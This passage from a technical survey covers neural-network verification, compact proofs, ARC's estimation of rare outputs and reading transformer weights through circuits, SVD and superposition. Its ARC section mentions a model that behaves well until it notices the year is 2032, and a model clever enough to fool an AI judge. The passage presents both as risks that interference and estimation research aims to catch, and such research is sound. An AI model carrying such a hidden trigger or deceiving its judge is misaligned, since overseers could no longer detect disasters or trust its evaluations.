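The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 problems start from a change to a single pixel, and even a network that large can be manageable when the region is small enough. The transformers have far fewer weights, but their nonlinear steps are more awkward to handle. Their designers had already made them narrow and shallow and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. They had also removed the images that an easy method could verify, so a verifier would probably do better than 123 out of 200 on ordinary images.

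Another tool, ACT, reported success on all 200 transformer problems. That isn't strong evidence, because the designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would have lost few points, if any. The organisers penalised ACT for ten results on other problems, and even α,β-CROWN for one. Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs, and many also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

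Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that a particular image keeps its label when its pixels change by a tiny amount, often 1/255 of the brightness scale. Such a proof covers infinitely many variations of one photograph but no other photographs. The competition's closest problems to language involve tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verified network for these has only about 4,000 weights, and the proofs don't cover the separate language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers for it.

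### Shorter proofs from understanding

Verifiers generally use only a network's architecture and weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove more with less calculation by first working out how the network does its task. They also wanted to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy across all inputs.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. On average, they answer correctly 99.92% of the time. The researchers found the same method in all of them. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

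The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. Brute force uses none of it and runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. This proves the model's exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

A faster proof treats attention and the direct path around it separately. Because of the way softmax averages, the model must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler ones right, each containing at most three different numbers. Checking those takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

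Still shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. For instance, they group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. One of the best needs about 2²¹ operations and guarantees only 70.2%. Without a trick for adding up the separate bounds, the guarantee falls to 34.9%.

Gross and colleagues concluded that shorter proofs seem to need and provide more understanding. They measured understanding by counting the free numbers a proof leaves unexplained, which fell from about 2³⁰ for brute force to between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the other proofs. They also found that proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for models that matched the explanation more closely. The evidence is only suggestive, as they admit, because it comes from one simple task and from proofs the same team designed.

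The main obstacle was noise. In these models, a single pattern accounts for almost all of the matrix that determines attention, and is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Replacing the whole matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and to save more work the researchers tried simplifying each of those separately, which left small errors that looked random. These errors mostly cancel in practice, but the researchers couldn't assume that in a proof without a reason, so they had to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel. The problem would get worse with depth, and their models had only one layer.

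A later paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. The grader converts the explanation into a program that calculates a guarantee, then checks how tight the guarantee is and how much calculation it takes. A vague or false explanation should score badly on at least one of these measures.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers larger models but makes narrower claims. Its method is meant to certify that a finding about a single input holds for all slightly altered versions of that input. In a test on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, it certified for 54% of 50 samples that the predicted next token would stay the same when the altered values stayed within a radius of 0.002. Some certificates were wrong. Raising a safety factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the known errors but cut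 the share of samples certified to 40%. A guarantee that depends on tuning this factor is weaker than a proof. The alterations are also so small that they would rarely, if ever, turn one real token into another.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that relaxing the worst-case assumption might solve the noise problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has made this its main line of research. ARC wants to use a network's weights to estimate its average output over a range of inputs, and to do this better than running the network on random samples would.

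The motive for this work is that random tests may never trigger a rare disaster. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it notices that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from the same year, shows how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one disaster would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the estimates.

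ARC conjectures that something similar is always possible. Its "matching sampling principle" is that every network has a short explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has no formal definition for. The main rule is that it must never assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling would give an estimated average near 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no other reason to expect anything but 0 would count those hundred inputs as 1 and still assume 0 for the rest.

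In 2025 ARC reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gave the first strong result for neural networks. The result covers MLPs whose weights are random, as they are before training.

The first layer is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and a neuron has weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum of its inputs also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Without choosing any inputs, we can calculate that the neuron's average output after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's algorithm describes the whole distribution at each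 layer using averages, correlations and some higher-order corrections called cumulants, and passes that description to the next layer.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed depth, its best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n to reach the same accuracy. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. For rare events, with enough computation for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The program still often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised it for real hardware.

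None of this works yet for trained networks, which are the ones people use. Training creates structure that the algorithm ignores, and ARC hopes to supply that structure as extra "advice". One of its researchers writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this. In separate experiments on transformers with one to four layers, the best estimates of how likely rare outputs were came from importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely.

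There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from its code beyond what running it would show. If someone scrambled a network this way, ARC's methods would fail on the weights alone. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms, which requires much more access than a weight file provides.

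### A proof is not an account of how the network works

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. The rule "Advise a strong right turn when an aircraft approaches from the left within 400 feet" is easy to write as limits on numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for honesty or for giving dangerous advice. ARC plans to have another AI system judge the outputs, but any estimate would then depend on what that judge classifies as a disaster, and a clever enough model might fool the judge.

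Even a perfect proof may explain nothing about how a network works, as with the exclusive-or network. Someone could read the entire brute-force calculation for the largest-of-four task without learning that the model attends to large numbers and copies them. The ACAS Xu proofs consist of bounds on hundreds of units and don't show why the network advises a left or right turn. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read. An algorithm could use such an explanation to estimate risks, but the algorithm's users would still not know how the model reaches its answers.

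Conversely, a good explanation can lead to a weak proof. The 151 transformers attend to the largest number and copy it. That summary is accurate, and most people could use it to predict the transformers' answers almost perfectly. Yet the proofs that relied on it most heavily guaranteed an accuracy of about 70% at best, because a proof has to account for the thousands of small numbers the summary leaves out, even though they almost never change the answer.

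## How can a transformer's computation be read from its weight matrices?

Someone who wants an explanation instead of a proof can start by multiplying matrices together. A single entry of W_V or W_O means little on its own, but a chain of matrices that starts at the embedding and ends at the unembedding has a token at each end, so every entry of the product links one word to another. Elhage and colleagues worked this out for small transformers, and much of the later work on reading transformer weights builds on their method. (Language models asked to read other networks' weights have since rediscovered parts of it, as a later section describes.)

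The method works best on attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues trained several of these, with up to two layers, so they could study attention by itself.

### The residual stream as a sum

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A later layer multiplies this sum by a matrix, which gives the same result as multiplying each part separately and adding the results. We can therefore study one earlier layer's direct effect on a later layer while ignoring the layers in between.

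Suppose a neuron writes (2, 0, 1) to a three-dimensional residual stream, and a neuron ten layers later reads the stream with weights (1, 5, −1). The dot product is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so each unit of activation in the first neuron adds 1 to the input of the second. Elhage and colleagues call this number a virtual weight. The model's files don't store virtual weights, but they can be calculated by multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change them.

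Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. So many neurons must share the same space in the stream, and some virtual weights are only a side effect of this sharing, which the next section discusses.

### Two tables for each attention head

In an attention-only transformer with one layer, there are only two ways for a token to affect the output. It can go straight from the embedding to the unembedding, or it can pass through one attention head. So the logits at any position are:

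logits = W_U·W_E·(current token) + Σ share × W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E·(attended token)

The sum covers every head and every position up to the current one, and "share" is the fraction of a head's attention that goes to that position. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else.

The product W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E is the head's OV circuit. It is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries show how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A second table, the QK circuit, determines the shares:

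score = (current token)ᵀ · W_Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·W_E · (attended token)

Here ᵀ means transposed, with rows and columns swapped. This table has a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns the scores into shares. (Word order adds further terms, which Elhage and colleagues mostly leave out.)

Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first can be anywhere earlier in the text. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", a head raises the logit of "nes", the next part of "Knesset". Another skip-trigram arises because the tokenizer treats " Ralph" with a space before it as one token but splits "Ralph" without a space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

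The tables also predict mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table covers all three words together. The QK table covers only "keep" and the current word, and the OV table covers only "keep" and the next word. Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs. Someone testing the model from outside might notice the odd phrase but would struggle to guess the cause.

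Each head has two tables, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues mostly looked for the largest entries. They compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, which isn't mysterious but is too big for anyone to remember in full. Comparing entries can also mislead. A high QK score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same current token, because adding 10 to all of them wouldn't change the attention shares. And a head may have a zero in its table because another head already does the job.

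### A test for copying

Nobody can read billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that would summarise a table. They were most interested in copying, where attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that same token. Their test uses eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if multiplying some nonzero vector by the matrix only scales the vector by λ. A positive eigenvalue in an OV table means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits.

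To turn this into a score, we can divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and two possible OV tables:

| Attended token | Twice the identity | Cyclic shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 2 to A | Adds 1 to B |
| B | Adds 2 to B | Adds 1 to C |
| C | Adds 2 to C | Adds 1 to A |

Twice the identity matrix stretches every vector by 2, so its eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 2. The score is 6/6 = 1, and the head copies. The cyclic shift has eigenvalues 1, −½ + 0.87i and −½ − 0.87i, which add up to 0 and each have an absolute value of 1. Its score is therefore 0/3 = 0, and the head never raises the logit of the token it attends to.

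A high score is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, suppose attending to A adds −1 to A's logit and 4 to B's, while attending to B adds −2 to A's logit and 5 to B's. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the score is a perfect 1, even though attending to A makes A less likely.

The test takes little computation because everything a head writes passes through a value vector of perhaps 64 numbers. The nonzero eigenvalues of the giant table are therefore the same as those of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V·W_E·W_U·W_O. In one of the one-layer models in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", 10 of the 12 heads seemed to be copying, and reading the largest entries by eye gave the same impression.

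### How heads in different layers connect

In a two-layer transformer, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, depending on whether the first head's output goes into the second head's queries, keys or values. Q- and K-composition change which positions the second head attends to, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

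To measure K-composition, they multiply the matrices and compare sizes:

score = ‖W_QK·W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖·‖W_OV‖)

W_QK is W_Qᵀ·W_K for the second-layer head, W_OV is W_O·W_V for the first-layer head, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the first head writes along one direction and the second head's keys read along one direction, the score is 1 when those directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Unrelated heads in a stream with 768 dimensions would score about 0.04 by chance, so the researchers subtract the score they'd expect from random matrices.

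After publication, the team found that its software had miscalculated even this simple measure by multiplying the matrices in the wrong order, a shortcut that preserves eigenvalues but not the norm ‖ ‖. The original diagram showed only one first-layer head feeding the second layer. The corrected diagram shows two second-layer heads also using another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

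### Finding an induction head

The strongest K-composition in this two-layer model belongs to induction heads. If the text so far is "A B C A", an induction head predicts B. We can work out how its weights must look by following the tokens through the model:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token. At B it copies information about A into the stream, so B's position now carries the tag "comes after A". Likewise C's position carries the tag "comes after B".
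2. At the final A, the second-layer head forms a query from A. The part of its score that depends on the tags is W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_OV·W_E, where W_OV belongs to the first-layer head. This is another table of token pairs. For the head to find the tag "comes after A", the table has to give its high scores to matching tokens, so it should pass the copying test.
3. The head now attends to B's position and has to raise the logit of B. So its own OV table should pass the copying test too.

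Suppose both tables are twice the identity. The query from the final A gives a score of 2 to B's position and 0 to the other three. After the softmax, B's position gets 71% of the attention and the others get just under 10% each. The head then adds 1.42 to the logit of B, 0.39 to A (which appears twice) and 0.19 to C, so B's logit rises the most.

An induction head can therefore be recognized in the weights by its strong K-composition with a previous-token head and by the positive eigenvalues of its matching and OV tables. When Elhage and colleagues plotted all the heads by how positive these eigenvalues were, every induction head was in the corner where both tables' eigenvalues were most positive. They had selected these heads for strong K-composition, but a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues, so the result is a fair test of the theory.

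The researchers found induction heads partly by static inspection and partly by running the model. They computed the composition scores and eigenvalues from the weights, but to learn what the heads did, they ran the model on the opening of a Harry Potter novel and looked at where each head attended. They then ran it on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help, and the heads still detected the repeats. They also ran ablations to check that V-composition, which they had ignored, made little difference.

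### What MLPs and normalisation change

The same analysis covers only a small part of an ordinary transformer. MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights, and their nonlinear function means we can't simply multiply their matrices together. We can still read some of their weights directly. In the first layer, the product of the MLP's input matrix and the embedding shows which tokens activate each neuron. In the last layer, the product of the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix shows which logits each neuron raises. Elhage and colleagues had little success in between, because most neurons were hard to interpret.

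Layer normalisation scales everything a layer reads in one forward pass by a shared factor that depends on the text. We can still compare entries within one layer's reading, but we can't compare paths that go through different layers, because each path picks up its own unknown factors.

Depth also multiplies the number of paths. GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, which allows 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from input to output, even without the MLPs. Nobody could read them all one by one. But Elhage and colleagues did find induction heads built in the same basic way in large models, so parts of those models are readable.

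### Reading every weight through the vocabulary

Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats every weight vector that reads from or writes to it as if it were at the start or end of the network, and compares that vector with the embeddings of all the tokens. For a neuron in the middle of an MLP, this gives one list of tokens that should activate it and another of tokens it should promote.

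Dar and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights. Some of its 384 attention heads link words by gender or geography, and others join fragments of words. Some neurons have lists about months or bodily organs. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 to tell good film reviews from bad ones, and subtracted the old weights from the new. Many of the differences projected to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This comparison can help an inspector who has both versions of a model work out what the extra training was for. It worked for the matrices that read from the stream but not for those that write to it, and the researchers didn't know why.

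The weakness of this evidence is that the examples were selected. Dar and colleagues picked the heads by hand. They drew the neurons at random, but only from the roughly 5% whose two lists shared at least 15% of their top 100 words. Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI company Conjecture, tried the published code in 2022 and called the headline results cherry-picked, since most neurons gave no clear topic.

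Dar and colleagues ran the model for one check. On 60 film reviews, the word lists of the most active weights overlapped more with the words in the stream than with those in a randomly chosen stream vector. In another experiment, they used the vocabulary to translate between two GPT-2 models, so that they could attach the last layers of a trained review classifier to a model that had not been trained on the task. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the other eight did no better than guessing, which gives 50%.

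The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that the main assumption behind all these projections is that a direction must represent the same word in the middle of the network as it does at the output. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They took directions that the weights write to the stream, added each one while the model ran, and compared the resulting change in logits with the change the vocabulary projection predicted. For MLPs in the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91, where 1 means the same order of tokens and 0 means no relation. In the first six layers, it was between −0.03 and 0.07. At least in this model, a word list from an early MLP is therefore nearly useless for predicting the output, because the many layers that follow can change what the MLP wrote.

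### Singular vectors instead of neurons

Millidge and Black suspected that neurons were the wrong unit. They used singular value decomposition, or SVD, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a strength σ, and writes the result along a direction u. The u's are perpendicular to each other, as are the v's, and the strongest piece comes first. Millidge and Black then looked up the directions in the vocabulary, as Dar and colleagues had done with neurons.

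In the same 345-million-weight GPT-2, this produced much clearer lists. One head in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings and newspapers. Random matrices gave no such topics. Millidge and Black spent about six hours labelling 960 directions from the MLPs by hand. They estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 directions in later layers were interpretable, while most in early layers were not. They got similar results by layer when they had GPT-3 label directions automatically, though GPT-3 tended to assign meanings to lists that had none.

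They also tested some directions by deleting them. Subtracting one late head's direction for fire from the weights made the model less likely to produce "fire" when the word fit the prompt, and deleting a direction for ice made "fire" more likely. But a single deletion rarely changed the text the model produced, probably because many layers do overlapping work.

SVD also has mathematical limits. When two strengths are equal, their directions are arbitrary; for twice the identity matrix, any set of perpendicular directions is correct. When strengths are merely close, small changes in the weights can mix their directions. A matrix that writes to a stream of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 perpendicular directions, so SVD can't separate more features than that, even if the model stores more. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares trained transformers with random matrices and finds signs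 of learning among the weakest pieces too, which inspectors tend to skip.

Manvi and Tajreen argue against applying SVD to a whole matrix. They cut each matrix into strips and decomposed each strip separately. In layer 12, after subtracting a random baseline, each direction from a strip accounted for an average of 12.2% of the MLP's output on real text, compared with 1.5% for each direction from the whole matrix. I think the gap is mostly an artefact of the measure.

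The comparison uses 36 directions of each sort at the default settings. Perpendicular directions capture separate parts of the output, so 36 of them can average at most 1/36 of it, or 2.8%. Directions from different strips can overlap, so the same part of the output can be counted for several of them. At 1.5% each, the 36 whole-matrix directions together would cover about half of the MLP's output.

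Millidge and Black never got readable lists from QK matrices, which they suspected deal more with syntax and position than with topics. These matrices may still contain features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions and one head that had to attend whenever the current token had one particular feature and an earlier token had another. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single strong piece, whose two directions matched the two features. Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly through the space, and approximate if they overlap only a little. They also report evidence from the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. To use the method on a real model, though, they run the model, record its activations and check which of the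 candidate directions appear.

Other researchers have stayed closer to pure static inspection. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies SVD only to the unembedding matrix, which is directly linked to words, and finds clusters of topically related words in three models. Some clusters contained ethically concerning vocabulary and remained after the developers had trained the models to behave as assistants. The clusters show which words a model groups together, but not that it would say them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reads the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by describing each singular vector as a combination of a few named concepts. It leaves the QK matrices and the MLPs to future work.

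### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

A much stronger test of an explanation is to replace the learned weights with new ones written from the explanation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for part of the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its middle layers has about ten neurons that each respond to curves at a different orientation.

Before the team could make sense of the weights, they had to learn what the neurons respond to, which meant running the network many times. They generated images that excite each neuron, collected photographs that do so, and drew artificial curves at every angle. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image, and a 5 × 5 grid gives 25 weights between two neurons. The grid between two curve detectors is easy to understand when viewed as a picture. Elhage and colleagues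 write that one curve excites the other along the curve's tangent. Curves facing the wrong way inhibit it. The same arrangement appears, rotated, for the other orientations, so a single rule explains many weights.

Cammarata and colleagues then wrote a program that sets the weights from such rules without any training, starting with simple edge detectors and working up through lines to curves. When they ran the resulting network, its neurons responded to curves much as the learned ones do. If the explanation had lacked something essential, the rebuilt detectors would probably have failed. The rules are still an approximation, because they leave out many small irregularities in the original weights.

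### How a transformer adds on a clock

The best-known reconstruction of a transformer with an MLP comes from Nanda and four co-authors in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer model to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the result wraps around to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock. It learned to do this with trigonometry:

1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle. The model uses five circles with different speeds w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
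2. Attention and the MLP combine the two inputs into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). This requires products, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the unembedding calculates cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)), and adds up the results for the five circles.

The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. Adding 113 to a + b moves the point by a whole number of turns, so wrapping around needs no separate step. The model needs several circles because a single low-frequency one would barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With the five circles above, weighted equally, it would score about −2 against 5.

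Nanda and colleagues could read the beginning and end of this algorithm from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix and found only a handful of frequencies. The product of the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix contained the same ones. For the middle step they had to run the model, because the products it computes depend on the softmax and the ReLUs. They ran it on all 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and found that most neurons followed a formula with a single frequency. Ablations confirmed that the model relied on these frequencies, since removing one of the five from the output badly hurt performance, while removing other frequencies did not.

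Even the part read from the weights required knowing which number each token represented. The waves appear only when the rows of the embedding matrix are in numerical order. If the vocabulary had been shuffled, the Fourier transform of the same weights would have shown something close to noise.

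## Why are the weights of most trained networks hard to read?

The clock network was readable because it did a single job and researchers knew which number each token represented. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for a huge number of jobs, and most of its intermediate results have no labels.

### Coordinates without meaning

Even the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues observed, the stream can be freely rotated. Suppose a two-dimensional stream stores feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1). Rotating it by 45 degrees puts A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71), so each coordinate now mixes A and B equally. Real streams have thousands of coordinates, so a single entry of a weight vector usually means nothing.

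Neurons are different because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation changed the answer, so we can't freely rotate a network's neurons. This encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that they may not. For instance, two features can be spread over two neurons so that each neuron responds to both features. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

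To find meaningful directions, researchers usually run the model, record its activations, and train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as combinations of a few features.

Directions may not be the right units either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, pushes the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each push the model towards one task, but push it towards a third, unrelated task when added together. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that the model's own directions do. But they do show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, and most methods for reading weights assume that it doesn't.

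### More features than dimensions

A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.016. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference if most features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom appear together.

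The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with 120 degrees between each pair. Every feature has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. Suppose a network writes the features into this space, reads them out along the same directions and applies ReLU:

| Features in the input | Read out as (A, B, C) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
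| A and B | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The weight of −0.5 between A and B matters only when both features are present, in which case each comes out at half strength. When A appears alone, the ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which is what B's output would have been anyway. Someone reading the weights would see the −0.5 and conclude that A suppresses B. They can ignore the weight if the features rarely occur together, like "this is Python code" and "this is a sonnet", but not if they often do, like "mentions a dog" and "mentions a cat". The weight is the same in both cases, and the file doesn't record which features occur together.

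Positive overlaps are harder to remove. Five features spaced evenly around a circle have dot products of 0.31 with their neighbours, which ReLU lets through. A bias of −0.31 would block them, but it would also cut each feature's own signal from 1 to 0.69.

### Interference weights

In the example, the −0.5 is an interference weight, which exists only because the features share a small space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied such weights in networks whose ideal weights were known. The first network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reproduce them, with each feature present 2% of the time. The ideal solution has 100 weights of 1, connecting each feature to itself, and 9,900 weights of 0.

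Twenty dimensions aren't enough for that. If the network keeps all 100 features at full strength, the squares of the 10,000 effective weights must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The 100 real weights, one per feature, account for 100 of this. The remaining 400 or more is spread over 9,900 spurious weights, 99 per feature, so their typical size is at least 0.2. (The same calculation for three features in two dimensions gives exactly 0.5.)

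Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from a different random start and compared the weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Someone who could retrain a model could use this comparison to tell real weights from interference, but an inspector with a single weight file has no second copy to compare.

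A reader could understand much of this first network by ignoring its small weights. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, which packs a more complicated circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions. Its real and interference weights overlap in size, as they seem to in actual language models, though the researchers couldn't keep all the realistic patterns when they trained it fully. In another experiment, with two groups of features that never appeared together, the weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense, because a connection between features that never appear together does no harm, so training doesn't push it to shrink. Some of the largest weights in a network could therefore be among the least important.

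Olah and colleagues consider two ways to separate real weights from interference. One is to expand the network so that every feature has its own dimension, train it further and see which weights change. The other is to remove each weight in turn and measure how much worse the model performs. Both require running the model, and both become impractical at scale. With 10 million features there are 100 trillion possible connections, and the researchers worry that large models will need billions of features. They also tried scores that take less computation, such as a weight's average effect on typical inputs. Of these, only the weight's size can be measured without running the model.

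The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They suggest that interference weights "may be the fundamental bottleneck" to understanding a whole model from its connections. They also think interference probably matters less for alignment than the real weights do, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference does affect the output, and one hypothesis is that it causes adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network.

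### The word that never follows

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) later reported interference in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights that an Anthropic team trained on text and code. In the product of the model's embedding and unembedding matrices, the largest entry for the token "IN" is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

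The model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with an "E" because its other parts outweigh the connection from "IN" to "utions". The team measured how much each connection changes the model's output probabilities, and the one to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting by this measure instead of by size put sensible capitalised endings at the top, with "E" second.

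The largest weights are sometimes informative. The team also looked at features, which it extracted from the MLP by running the model. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to pieces of Chinese characters, but for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they point to Arabic script. Another feature is active on line breaks in code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token is weak. Someone who read only the direct weights would misunderstand this feature, because attention supplies the signal to activate and the direct weights mostly stop it from responding to other kinds of white space.

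The model's 2.9 million weights became about 331 million connections when the team wrote out every link between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The team scored them all on roughly 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss, the error that training reduces, by only about 0.01 from around 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of connections helped the model at least slightly on average. So even without the interference, a one-layer model would still have tens of millions of connections to explain. The team concluded that removing interference isn't enough, and that explaining the model probably requires better units than tokens and features.

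### Interactions of any degree

In a linear layer, each input has a fixed effect on each output regardless of the other inputs. A nonlinear function removes that guarantee. Consider a neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

This gives 1 only when all three inputs are 1, so it equals the product x₁·x₂·x₃. Changing one input from 0 to 1 has no effect unless the other two are already 1. With the same three weights but a bias of 0 instead of −2, the neuron would count how many inputs are 1. With 20 inputs and a bias of −19, it would respond only when all 20 are 1.

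A table of pairs, like the ones for attention heads, can't capture this. A neuron that reads 4,096 features could respond to any of 8.4 million pairs or 11.4 billion triples, as well as larger combinations. Its weights limit which combinations can activate it, but working out which ones actually do requires knowing which features occur together and how strongly. Later layers then combine the results again. (Some designs, covered in the next section, allow only pairs within each layer.)

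### Normalisation connects everything

Normalisation also makes a zero weight an unreliable sign that an entry doesn't affect a neuron. A common version divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and a neuron reads only the first entry, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. The root mean square is 2.12, so the neuron receives 3/2.12 − 1 = 0.41 and becomes active. Now suppose an unrelated feature adds 4 to the second entry. The root mean square rises to 3.54, the neuron receives 3/3.54 − 1 = −0.15, and ReLU turns it off, even though its weight on the second entry is zero.

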